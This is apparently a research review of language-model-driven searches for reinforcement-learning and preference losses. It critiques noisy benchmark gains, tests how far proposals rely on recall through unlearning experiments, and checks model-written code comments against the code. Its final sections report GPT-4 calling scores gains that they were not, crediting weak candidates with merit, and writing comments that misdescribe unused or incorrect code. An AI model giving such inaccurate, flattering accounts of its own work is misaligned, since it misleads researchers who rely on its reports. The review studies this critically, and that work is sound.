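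Evidence from the archive for POISE's method of choosing parents is mixed. POISE develops three parents at a time, and in 11 of 21 comparable rounds the best later descendant did not come from the highest-scoring parent. Xia and colleagues take this as a reason to look beyond current scores. However, when they compared pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent had the better descendant in 26 of 50 pairs, about as often as expected by chance. The scores of the chosen parents therefore barely predicted which would have the better descendant, as one would expect if the differences between the scores were mostly noise.

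### The formulas of the two best algorithms

The second-best algorithm, AV-GRPO, takes its name from analytic-variance scaling:

σ = √(mean of r² − μ²),  A_i = (r_i − μ) / max(σ, σ_min)

AV-GRPO's formula subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which gives the variance measured in the samples, although Xia and colleagues present it as an alternative to that variance. With two correct answers out of eight, the standard deviation is √(0.25 − 0.0625) = 0.433, the same as in GRPO. AV-GRPO's parent, BN-GRPO, divided by a single standard deviation for the whole batch and scored only 44.2. AV-GRPO thus mostly went back to GRPO's scaling.

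The lower limit σ_min does distinguish AV-GRPO from GRPO, but it matters only when the rewards in a group are close together. For example, if all eight answers are wrong and one also loses 0.1 for bad formatting, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would give the only wrong answer among eight. With a σ_min of 0.2, the advantage would be −0.44. AV-GRPO also has a stricter format penalty and a smaller bonus for varied output, and Xia and colleagues attribute its gain to the changes together.

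The best algorithm, VM-AV-GRPO, adds validity masking. It addresses a real flaw in mixing format and correctness in one reward. If badly formatted answers earn −1, wrong ones 0 and correct ones 1, a group of five badly formatted and three wrong answers has a mean of −0.625. The wrong answers are above the mean, so training makes them *more* likely. VM-AV-GRPO gives every badly formatted answer a fixed penalty and computes the statistics from the others alone:

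μ = (correct answers + a) / (valid answers + a + b),  σ = √(μ(1 − μ))

The constants a and b pull μ away from 0 and 1. The paper doesn't give their values. The table shows their effect with a = b = 1 when all eight answers are valid. Each cell gives the advantage of a correct answer, then that of a wrong one.

| Correct answers | GRPO and AV-GRPO | Dr. GRPO | VM-AV-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / −0.33 |
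| 1 of 8 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.88 / −0.13 | 2.00 / −0.50 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 1.53 / −0.65 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.13 / −0.88 | 0.50 / −2.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0.33 / – |

Xia and colleagues attribute the success of this line of algorithms to stronger updates from rare correct answers. With these constants, however, VM-AV-GRPO updates less strongly on a lone correct answer than GRPO does. This could reverse if *a* were much smaller relative to *b*.

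The formula also produces a signal when all the answers are wrong, and this signal makes them all less likely. The reflection on FA-GRPO, another algorithm from the same search, described the effect of this kind of penalty as "directionless repulsion", because the penalty discourages wrong answers without showing the model what to do instead. FA-GRPO's successor, DFR-GRPO, ranks the wrong answers by how uncertain the model was about their tokens, so that some get a positive signal. It scored 49.0, compared with 49.9 for FA-GRPO.

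VM-AV-GRPO also divides the penalty for a valid wrong answer by the answer's length relative to the average, with this ratio limited to between 0.5 and 2. Such an answer gets half the penalty if it is twice the average length. GRPO's original averaging over each answer's tokens has a similar effect, which Dr. GRPO was designed to remove because it encourages long wrong answers.

### The gain from 47.8 to 52.5

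The fitness, called "Overall", is a weighted average of scores on six math tests. The two AIME contests, with 30 problems each, each have a weight of 0.2, and the other four tests each have a weight of 0.15. On the AIME and AMC contests, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 answers is correct. On the other three tests, the model gives one answer per problem, without random sampling.

| Test | Answers per problem | GRPO (%) | VM-AV-GRPO (%) | Contribution to the gain |
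|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 32 | 26.7 | 43.3 | +3.33 |
| AIME 2024 | 32 | 50.0 | 53.3 | +0.67 |
| AMC | 32 | 84.3 | 88.0 | +0.54 |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 72.4 | 73.6 | +0.18 |
| Minerva | 1 | 24.6 | 24.3 | −0.06 |
| OlympiadBench | 1 | 35.4 | 35.3 | −0.02 |

Most of the gain comes from AIME 2025, where the number of solved problems rose from 8 to 13. The three tests with a single answer contain more than 1,400 problems but contributed only 0.1 points.

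Counting the best of 32 answers makes a small test even noisier. A problem that the model gets right in 2% of attempts has a 48% chance of counting as solved. If each AIME contest had eight such problems, sampling alone would give Overall a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The highest-scoring of 63 equally good algorithms would then look about 3 points better than it was, even without variation between training runs.

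The full results show signs of such noise. One variant solved four more problems than GRPO on AIME 2025 but four fewer on AIME 2024, and its Overall score was only 45.6. More than half of the variants beat GRPO on AIME 2025, including many that did worse overall, so GRPO's 8 solved problems may have been low by chance.

Xia and colleagues call the six tests held-out because the model didn't train on their problems. But the search used the Overall score to choose parents and the winner, so all six tests influenced the selection. They report one result per algorithm and no repeat runs with different seeds. Google researchers were more careful in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where AlphaEvolve wrote code for small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They ran several seeds within each fitness evaluation and compared the results with held-out measures.

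Part of the gain could still be real. VM-AV-GRPO adjusts the bonus for varied output during training, and more varied answers raise the chance that at least one of 32 is right without improving the model's single best guess. That would fit the pattern in the table, but the likely cause would then be the bonus, which is an ordinary training setting. Retraining GRPO, AV-GRPO and VM-AV-GRPO with five seeds each would take 15 runs, less than a quarter of the number in the original search. Reporting average accuracy over the 32 answers on a newer contest would remove much of the remaining doubt.

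A second search looked for algorithms that shorten the model's answers without losing accuracy. Six of its ten variants produced shorter answers. The best, DACE-GRPO, rewards brevity only among correct answers, and rewards it less on hard problems. It cut the average length from 474 to 336 words while Overall rose to 51.7. All of that rise came from the two AIME contests, where the model solved six more problems in total. The reduction in length is better evidence of an effect, since it is averaged over all six tests. Rewarding brevity only among correct answers wasn't enough by itself, because DCBE-GRPO did that too, yet its answers became a third longer and its Overall fell to 27.8.

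### Tuning the settings instead

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built at Amazon that adjusts the settings of GRPO training but doesn't write new formulas. A language model looks at the metrics and plots of a run, picks a saved checkpoint and continues training from there with different settings, which produces a schedule of several phases. A second agent checked each run every 15 minutes and stopped 62% of them early.

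The settings include the learning rate, answer length, KL penalty, clipping range and a switch for normalizing the advantages. The last three let LLMZero change the loss within limits. On a chemistry task, for example, the agent turned normalization on and widened the clipping range in the second phase. Across its best schedules, it changed the KL penalty in 12 of the 13 transitions.

Fang and colleagues chose each schedule using 500 validation questions and reported its score on 500 others, whereas the POISE search did not separate the two. The table gives test scores in percent for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. "Fixed schedule" is a schedule that LLMZero found on a different task, reading sheet music.

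| Task | Untrained | Standard recipe | Random search | Fixed schedule | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on scientific papers | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.2 | 42.6 |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 |
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 40.5 |

With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so LLMZero's lead over random search is unclear in chemistry and modest in general science. The lead is clearest on sheet music, where LLMZero scored 82.2% and random search scored 74.4%. When limited to one phase, LLMZero scored only 72.8% on that task. In a separate test on sheet music with different software, hiding everything but the reward from the agent lowered the average score from 61.5% to 49.5%. A proposer therefore seems to do better when it can also see how training went.

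In the chemistry results above, trying eight random settings gained 6.4 points over the standard recipe, more than VM-AV-GRPO's lead over GRPO in POISE. Xia and colleagues kept GRPO's settings fixed and reported no tuned baseline, so a better-tuned GRPO might have matched VM-AV-GRPO.

### Agents with a freer hand

In EvoTrainer, by Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrainer*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could propose changes to almost any part of a GRPO run, while people approved each run. For software engineering tasks, it kept a GRPO core with DAPO's wider upper clipping limit and worked mainly on the reward:

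reward = correct + 0.1 · followed instructions + 0.1 · searched before editing + 0.15 · tested after editing

Searching and testing have unequal weights to avoid ties in reward. When both earned 0.1, a failed attempt that only searched got the same reward as one that only tested. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, and ties shrink those differences. The agent also filtered out groups in which every reward was the same, much as DAPO does. The trained model solved 38.2% of 77 held-out tasks, compared with 33.8% for the researchers' best recipe. This 4.4-point lead is uncertain because there were so few tasks and only one training seed.

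*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps GRPO and has a language model write and refine the reward function.

In Athanor, a system from ByteDance, four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had 104 hours to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen base model and were allowed to rewrite the training algorithms (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agents raised the model's score from 9.2 to 48.2 on a held-out set of tests that they didn't know existed. The model's official instruction-tuned version scored 47.9.

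They did this without a new loss, using only known methods: fine-tuning on examples, GRPO, averaging the weights of several models, and training on the model's own best answers. Their one notable change to GRPO was to have the model write a quarter of its practice answers without random sampling. One agent had noticed that the model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely token, as it had to on five of the six development tests. GRPO didn't correct this because it trained on randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop. Together with a new set of training problems, the change raised the development score from 49.7 to 57.3.

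The agents also measured how much selection inflated their scores. They retested 23 of their best models with new evaluation seeds. The original scores were higher for 19 of the models, and the average drop across all 23 was 0.4 points. This retest measures only the randomness of testing a finished model. The POISE scores also vary between training runs and depend more heavily on small contests, so selection probably inflated them more.

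Other work from 2026 mostly concerns data and complete training pipelines, as the overview in *RSI-Prime* (2026) shows. *TrainExplorer* (2026) takes training strategies from published papers and changes one component at a time, so it is easier to tell what caused a gain than in POISE, which makes several changes at once. In *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, a Microsoft benchmark, one agent used fine-tuning and standard GRPO to raise a model's score on simulated household tasks from 6.0 to 93.3, but the gain on a search task was within the noise. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) cites a finding that such agents can fix technical faults but rarely reconsider their strategy.

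None of these projects produced a new preference loss. No large laboratory seems to have published a search in which a language model writes the loss for one of the laboratory's main models, though laboratories may be running such searches internally. In the published work, agents that could choose what to change achieved their largest gains with standard losses.

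## How much the proposals depend on what the model has read

Nearly every part of the discovered losses appears in published papers, and most of those papers were probably in the proposers' training data. This doesn't prove that the proposers needed them to find the losses. A direct test would repeat the same search with a proposer whose training data contained no text with the loss or its parts, and check whether it found the same loss. No one can run this test on the DiscoPOP search, because it would need a GPT-4 trained without any text about the exponential loss, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the proposals themselves and from experiments on other kinds of algorithms, in which researchers added knowledge to the prompt or removed it from the model.

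### Recall, recombination and derivation

Recall means the model proposes a loss that people already use for the same purpose. In the CIFAR-10 trial, for example, GPT-4 first proposed cross-entropy with label smoothing, which has been a standard choice for image classifiers since 2016.

Recombination joins known parts into a loss that no one had published. LRML is an example, since its two losses and the sigmoid that weights them were all already known.

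Derivation starts from a requirement and works out a formula that meets it, so a model can do it without having seen the formula before. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss this way, in four steps from the goal of RLHF. Among the searches, validity masking in POISE comes closest to a derivation, because the arithmetic alone shows that the group's average should leave out badly formatted answers. But POISE also gave its proposer ideas from published papers, so the proposer may have copied the masking from one of them.

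The finished code doesn't show whether a model recalled a loss, recombined known parts or derived it, since each route could produce the same line. But the routes require different training data. Recall requires the loss itself, recombination requires only its parts, and derivation requires only the mathematics. The parts are hard to withhold, because removing the exponential loss from the training data would mean deleting AdaBoost and many textbook chapters, and e^(−x) would still be one of the most obvious decreasing functions to try.

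### Signs of dependence in the searches

Lu and colleagues told GPT-4 to "reference prior literature", and they describe the model's extensive knowledge as an advantage over searches that need a hand-built list of operations. They also argue that human creativity limits hand-written losses, but a model that learned from human writing may share much of that limit.

The opening message included code for four published losses, so any model would have had those four available when it wrote its first proposal, whatever its training data contained. Tang and colleagues' list of classification losses was only a few months old and may well not have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 hardly needed the list, because the prompt pointed it to the same older literature, and GPT-4 and Tang and colleagues both arrived at the exponential loss.

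Asking a model for a new algorithm apparently doesn't stop it from relying on what it has read. Sygkounas and colleagues asked for a "completely new" algorithm whose learning signal "replaces the standard value/policy gradient paradigm", and they banned certain methods by name. CG-FPD, one of the resulting algorithms, still uses two of the banned methods.

The robust critic losses that recur in RLDiscover's programs also look like recall. Comparing the language model's training cutoff (the date its training data end) with the publication dates of similar methods would help to check this, but Li and colleagues withhold the model's name for anonymity. They say they will name it in the final version of the paper.

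Searches also tend to need a good starting algorithm, as in the 2025 comparison by Goldie and colleagues. They get this algorithm from the prompt rather than from the model's memory, so researchers can measure its effect more easily because they control the prompt.

### Knowledge placed in the prompt

In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of a prompt shape the code that a language model writes. The model wrote black-box optimizers rather than losses. These optimizers look for the best input to a function using only the results of the inputs they try. The prompts contained a description of the task, the current best program's code and fitness, and an instruction either to refine that program or to write a different one.

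They estimated each part's influence with a method called AttnLRP, which takes the score the model gives to an output token and passes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until every prompt token has a share. The table gives the average share per prompt token, in thousandths.

| Model | Example code | Refine-or-create instruction | Fitness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.23 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
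| Qwen3 14B | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.68 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.02 | 2.53 | 0.29 |

A token of example code had between 3 and 13 times as much influence as a token of the part with the fitness value. In Huang and colleagues' loop, the model can do without that value because the program itself keeps the better algorithm and shows it to the model. The search did worse without scores in Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, but there GPT-4 had to use the scores to decide which earlier loss to build on.

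Huang and colleagues then built a search around example code. It starts from one of five known, strong optimizers, and every tenth proposal must refine one of those five. The six systems they compared it with started from random search, and every system could test 100 proposals. On 24 problems with continuous variables, the new search beat the best of the six systems' average scores by 23% with GPT-5 Nano and 22% with Qwen3 Coder Flash, but was about 1% behind with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On 23 problems with binary variables, it led by at most 5% and was slightly behind with GPT-5 Nano.

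The new search has an advantage in the comparison because it starts with more knowledge than the competing methods. Several of those methods choose and combine candidates in much more elaborate ways, but this did not make up for the missing examples. In a separate test, removing the best of the known optimizers from the set made the results much worse. The full method also did better than a version that started from a known optimizer but never returned to the set, and a version that refined only known optimizers, so the examples helped most in combination with the search.

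In one run, an example strongly steered the proposals that followed. The 41st proposal refined a newly inserted optimizer, and its code had little in common with the first 40. The proposals after it resembled the 41st rather than the earlier ones, and the same thing happened at the 51st. In the DiscoPOP search, the prompt used DPO as a template, and all seven listed losses contain DPO's logistic function. Repeating the search with other opening losses would show how much of that is due to the template.

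Starting code also makes success more likely. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, which generates research tasks in 14 areas of machine learning. Each task names the parts of an algorithm that an agent must write, such as the loss or the optimizer. The files for these parts contain either a working standard version or only an empty function with its inputs and outputs. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 tried both kinds of task in eight areas, including reinforcement learning.

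When the model started from working code, 92.4% of attempts produced a valid solution, compared with 75.4% when it started from empty files. Goldie and colleagues also rated the quality of the solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. Working code scored 1,101 and empty files 899, which means that working code should win about 76% of comparisons. Part of that advantage probably reflects failed attempts, because the scoring ranks whichever side has more valid solutions first. In an informal check, the researchers found that solutions that started from working code often stayed close to it. Starting from a template therefore seems to make a search more reliable but less varied.

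The empty files also test recall, since an agent could fill them with the standard algorithm from memory. Goldie and colleagues gave empty files to three open models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B. Between 52% and 66% of the models' attempts across all areas were valid, and none of the models matched the standard algorithms on average. Having read about an algorithm evidently doesn't ensure that a model can write it into an unfamiliar program. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

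Advice in the prompt can be too specific. Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 tasks. The instructions based on a single task dealt mostly with scores in the game *Breakout*, while those based on 30 tasks contained broader principles of machine learning. On data the agent had not seen, the broader instructions led by 102 Elo points in the ten areas used for tuning and by 41 points in four other areas.

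### Making a model forget an algorithm

Changing the prompt does not change the model's memory. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to change the memory itself. They chose 20 well-known computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, made a language model forget one of them, and tested whether the model could reinvent it.

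The technique is called unlearning. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on refusals to questions about the target algorithm, then trained it with GRPO on more such questions. An answer earned a reward of 1 if an LLM judge found that it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. The researchers also included ordinary math and programming examples in the training data to preserve the model's other abilities.

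The forgetful model then received a programming problem that required an algorithm as fast as the target. The model could run code, and a submission succeeded only if it passed all the tests within a time limit. After a failed submission, the same model wrote a diagnosis of the error and tried again. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and an explanation of every step. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

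| Model | Version | No hint | General hint | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Original | 80.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| | After unlearning | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Original | 38.0 | 39.6 | 44.8 |
| | After unlearning | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Original | 80.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| | After unlearning | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the three models together reinvented 11 of the 20 algorithms and failed on the other 9 in every attempt. Difficulty explains most of the difference. They reinvented 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming website rates as easier and none of the six rated as harder.

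The exception among the easier algorithms is majority vote, which finds an item that makes up more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adds 1 for each match, subtracts 1 for each mismatch, and takes a new candidate when the counter reaches zero. Without hints, the original models solved this problem in 63% to 96% of attempts, and the models that had forgotten the algorithm never did. When given every step, the models that had forgotten it succeeded in 44% to 100% of attempts, so evidently the hard part was thinking of the algorithm rather than writing it down.

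Zhao and colleagues suggest treating these recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on a model's ability to invent, because some knowledge may survive the unlearning. After unlearning, 18% to 28% of the answers to test questions still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm. Gemma solved the Dijkstra problems in 52% of attempts before unlearning and 88% after.

Other errors push the rates down, however. Unlearning also damaged general ability. Gemma's score on the AIME 2025 math contest fell from 82% to an average of 68%, and to 46% in the version that had forgotten how to invert the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in file compression. Neither of the original Qwen models could produce Strassen's fast matrix multiplication without a hint, so their failure after unlearning can't be attributed to forgetting. The recovery rates could therefore be too high or too low. The researchers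 also ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm.

The results with hints that explain every step suggest only that the models could still program, since such hints reveal the invention.

### Names as cues

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged but prevented it from writing the names of algorithms by blocking the tokens that begin those names, including misspellings. For the Dijkstra problems, they blocked 42 tokens for one model. Across four models, the average success rate without hints fell by 23 percentage points. The two largest models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, fell by 18 and 21 points, so the effect isn't limited to very small models.

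Models could often still produce simple algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking no longer wrote "Dijkstra", but it described choosing the node with the smallest distance so far and then updating its neighbors, and its code passed. On a problem that calls for the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two, the same model considered only cutting off single nodes, and its success rate fell from 70% to zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that names help a model retrieve what it has read.

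Blocking names also blocks some ordinary text. The Dijkstra list includes the single letters "d" and "D", which are common in code, and the start of the word "Short". The blocked models lost 3.7 and 6.0 points on general tests of programming and mathematics. These losses are much smaller than the drop on the algorithm problems, so the side effects probably explain only part of that drop.

In the DiscoPOP search, GPT-4 had to fill in the "thought" field before the code, so it could name a technique such as focal loss and then write its formula. If naming a technique helps the model recall its formula here too, this reply format may favor recall.

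Feedback did not make up for missing knowledge in the unlearning experiment. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5% of attempts without a diagnosis of its errors, 30.1% with its own diagnoses, and 36.6% with those of a stronger model. But it recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms in all three settings, so feedback helped it succeed more often on algorithms it could already recover without helping it recover new ones. A loss search often gives much less informative feedback than these diagnoses.

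The comparison with loss searches is limited because a graph algorithm has several steps that work only together, whereas CELL is the average of two known functions. A model that had never seen CELL could easily find it, as GPT-4 did. An unlearning test for losses would therefore have to remove a loss's components as well as the loss itself. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes this kind of test for scientific results in general. Researchers would remove a result together with its supporting lemmas, its paraphrases and anything that implies it in several steps, then check whether the model can derive it again from permitted premises. For DPO, they would have to remove logistic regression and the Bradley–Terry model, among other things. A model without these would hardly be useful for proposing losses, so its failure would be difficult to interpret.

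Zhao and colleagues conclude more broadly that current models have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms, but their evidence comes from fairly small models. In 2026, stronger models settled well-known open problems in mathematics, for which they had no published solution to recall. These models may still have combined published techniques, and their success doesn't show that the models used in the loss searches went as far beyond published work.

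### Checking discoveries on hidden problems

Testing a loss on new problems can help show whether it succeeds because of sound general knowledge or because the search tuned it to its test tasks. DiscoGen was built to make this distinction. Goldie and colleagues use a fixed selection of its tasks, DiscoBench, to compare agents. In one task, an agent must write the loss for a reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from an empty function that takes a batch of experience and must return a single number. The agent has up to 80 steps for reading files and running code, and it can train on simplified versions of the Atari games *Breakout* and *Freeway*. The program does not create the hidden part of the task until the agent submits the loss. This part trains new agents on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*.

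The next table shows how many Elo points behind the standard algorithms each model was. It covers all the DiscoBench tasks in which an agent writes a single part of an algorithm, including this one.

| Model | Valid attempts | Deficit on known data | Deficit on hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 92 | 134 |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 148 | 209 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 204 | 189 |

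Two of the three models fell further behind the standard algorithms on the hidden data. DeepSeek-V3.2's expected share of wins against them dropped from 37% to 32%. Goldie and colleagues see signs that the agents overfit their solutions to the known data. The standard algorithms have an advantage on hidden data because people have already tried them on many problems and kept what works widely. A model whose proposals stay close to published work benefits from some of that testing.

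A model may still rely on recall when the test data are hidden. *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* are common test games, so its training data may include which methods do well on them, even if no one tells the model that they are part of the task. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version with datasets that they don't name publicly. This would reduce the risk that the training data describe the test, but the training data would still include the published losses.

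They also examined two of the agents' solutions that did especially well on hidden data, as examples of whether the solutions were new. One is a loss for training a language model to predict the next word. It subtracts 0.1 from the correct word's score, multiplies all the scores by 10 and computes the cross-entropy with label smoothing. It then adds 0.01 times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities.

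The subtraction comes from face verification, where a clear margin between people is desirable. It is an odd choice for language, where several words can be equally suitable. The other two parts work against each other, since label smoothing discourages certainty and a penalty on entropy encourages it. Goldie and colleagues present the loss as a real discovery rather than a tuned standard algorithm, and they trace the margin and the smoothing to published papers. The loss clearly recombines existing ideas, one of them from an unexpected field.

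Two hand-picked successes cannot show how common such cases are. Goldie and colleagues note that searching through all the solutions would be difficult, but without the unsuccessful proposals, no one can tell whether unusual combinations do better than familiar ones or whether the agents just produce many of both.

### What a decisive test would require

The proposer should have a known training cutoff, and the target should be a loss that appeared after it. For example, researchers could take a model whose training data end before May 2023, when DPO came out, and give it the KL-penalized RLHF objective. If it wrote −log σ(βρ), it could not have recalled the loss from the DPO paper. Models with early cutoffs are also weaker, though, so a failure might reflect poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Newer models reason better, but their training data are more likely to include the target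 loss. Training a strong new model on filtered data would avoid this trade-off, but Zhao and colleagues consider it too expensive even for their much simpler test.

Each candidate would also need a literature search, including the ones that scored badly. Comparing the slopes of losses would work better than searching for names or matching code, which would miss too much because the same function can be written in many forms. If one loss is a positive multiple of another plus a constant, their slopes are proportional everywhere, and training differs only in the effective learning rate. Some matches take more work to find, such as the one between DQNReg and DQN with slightly lower rewards. The search should cover classification and robust statistics as well as preference optimization, and the results should list functions that were already known separately from those with only known parts.

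Losses designed by human researchers should go through the same check, because people also build on what they have read. A finding that 90% of a model's proposals consist of published parts would mean little if the figure for human proposals were the same.

The last requirement is to compare the search with recall alone. One version of the search would run as usual, while in the other the same model would list published losses that might suit the task, without seeing any scores. Both would get the same number of inner training runs, and the researchers would compare the best losses on held-out tasks. Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 search without scores is the closest existing experiment, but GPT-4 could still invent losses and combine known ones. With DiscoPOP's setup, testing 100 recalled losses would take as long as the original search. Retraining the best five losses from each version five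 times, to reduce the effect of chance, would add 25 hours.

In a smaller experiment, researchers could block terms such as "hinge", "focal" and "Huber" in the proposer's output and count how often the same functions still appear. This would need no inner training runs, because it concerns only which losses the model proposes, not how well they work.

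## Whether the code and the stated reasons explain the loss

A language model that proposes a loss usually also names it, comments the code and writes a few sentences on why the idea should work. This text can misdescribe what the code computes, even when the code is easy to read. Even an accurate description doesn't establish why the language model proposed the loss or why the loss trains a good model, if it does.

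### What readable code makes possible

LRML is three lines of code, so anyone can plot it, differentiate it by hand and copy it into another training program. A short calculation shows that it first pushes the model toward the rejected answer. A neural network used as a loss is harder to examine. The network in Learned Policy Gradient has about 200,000 parameters and processes sequences of 20 steps, so no single plot shows what it does. Smaller networks are easier to examine. Learned Policy Optimization depends only on the advantage and the probability ratio, so Goldie and colleagues could plot its gradients, and its inventors wrote a formula by hand to imitate it.

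In their 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues used their own judgment to rate language model proposals as more readable than formulas fitted to a network, because the fitted formulas contain many unexplained constants while the language model explains its proposals in plain text. The higher rating depends partly on these explanations, which help a reader only if they are accurate.

Reading the code can help explain a score. Evolution improved Li and colleagues' own SAC by only 1.4% on the walking task Ant, and the score alone can't show whether the task left little room for improvement or the search did poorly. They found three of the five functions unchanged in the winning program, including the critic loss, a plain squared error that the winners on the other 16 tasks had replaced. They concluded that the search had explored too little and that a stronger starting program would help. The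 search that started from CleanRL's code gained 27.3%.

The diagnosis is reasonable but uncertain. Two heavily rewritten programs, for a four-legged robot and a driving task, also gained only 0.9% and 1.4%. The Ant result is noisy, with returns of 4,458, 3,440 and 3,301 before evolution and 3,130, 3,283 and 4,945 after. The paper is unclear about which Ant program kept the squared error. In one passage, it is the program that gained 1.4%. In another, the count of 16 out of 17 covers each task's best program from either set of searches, which for Ant would be the one that gained 27.3%. In that case the squared error would hardly explain the failure. Putting a robust loss into the weaker program and retraining it would test the diagnosis directly.

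### Names and comments against the code

The highest-scoring loss in the DiscoPOP search is the "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss", or DBAQL. A quantile is a value below which a given share of the data falls, such as the median. Slightly simplified, GPT-4's code is:

```
quantile = 0.5 + 0.01 * (sigmoid(rho.mean()) - 0.5)
c = sigmoid(rho.var()) * 1.0
logistic = -logsigmoid(0.05 * rho / 0.9)
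exponential = exp(-0.05 * rho * 0.9)
loss = c * logistic + (1 - c) * exponential
```

The variable from the first line is never used again, so deleting that line doesn't change the loss or its gradient. The factor 1.0 in the second line, which GPT-4 named the "dynamic blend rate", also has no effect. Of the four constants GPT-4 defined at the top of the function, only the 0.9 affects training. Lu and colleagues left the quantile out of their formula for the loss but kept the loss's name.

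The first line wouldn't compute a quantile even if the code used it. Suppose the two pairs in a batch have ρ = 4 and ρ = 10, so the median is 7. The line gives 0.505, because it starts from 0.5, the *rank* of the median, and adds at most 0.005. AQL, the "adaptive quantile loss", uses the same expression and subtracts the result from ρ, although a rank and a log-ratio are different kinds of quantity. GPT-4's comments there describe a "moving quantile", but the function stores nothing between batches, so it can't update a quantile over time. AQFL, the third loss with "quantile" in its name, multiplies the spread of ρ by an average of sigmoids, which gives 0.09 for the same two pairs. By contrast, the adaptive critic loss from RLDiscover calls a real quantile function and carries the result over to the next step.

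GPT-4's comment on one branch of the policy focused loss is misleading. It says the branch emphasizes incorrect predictions, and the branch does double the hinge loss for pairs the model orders wrongly. But the code omits β, so some of these pairs stop influencing training before the model orders them correctly.

A reader can understand an RLDiscover function correctly and still be wrong about what happens in training. All four evolved DQN programs contain code for combining two critics, inherited from a template shared with SAC. DQN has one critic, so the training program never runs that code. In three of the four programs, the language model's comment still describes the new way of combining critics as the main change. The comment for LunarLander also describes a gradual adjustment of the discount factor γ, which is in the same unused branch.

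Li and colleagues found these errors by tracing which code runs instead of relying on the comments. If they had treated the unused code as active, they would have counted four DQN programs with a new value target instead of none. They also found that the evolved PPO program for Hopper has a reversed sign, so it penalizes randomness instead of rewarding it. The program still raised the average return from 1,920 to 3,526, so a good score does not show that every part works as its name suggests.

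### Reasons and scores in the run log

The published DiscoPOP log contains GPT-4's reasons for 18 proposals and its comments on earlier results. The table compares some of these statements with the code and the scores.

| Proposal | GPT-4's account | Code or fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed margin | Beat the hinge loss and IPO | 7.709, compared with 7.881 and 7.840 |
| 3. Logistic plus hinge loss | Slightly beat the logistic loss | 7.738, compared with 7.888 |
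| 8. Temperature scaling | Counters overconfidence | Same as DPO with β = 0.025 |
| 11. Decaying weights | Favors the model's recent decisions | Weights depend on a pair's place in the batch |
| 17. Separate terms with margins | Fixed margin didn't help | Margins shift each input by only 0.005 |

The first two statements are false, although all the scores were in the conversation. The errors also tend to overrate the candidates. GPT-4 commented on 13 scored proposals and credited seven with some gain or merit, but only one of the seven, PADLL, had beaten DPO. Some of these comments are fair if they refer to a gain over the previous candidate.

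The name "temperature scaling" wrongly explains the loss in the eighth proposal. Temperature scaling normally softens a trained classifier's probabilities, but GPT-4 divided ρ by 2 inside the training loss, which is the same as halving β. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, the DPO loss is lowest at βρ = log 4, or about 1.39, so ρ is about 28 with β = 0.05 and about 55 with β = 0.025. If training reached this minimum, the change would make the model favor the chosen answer more strongly.

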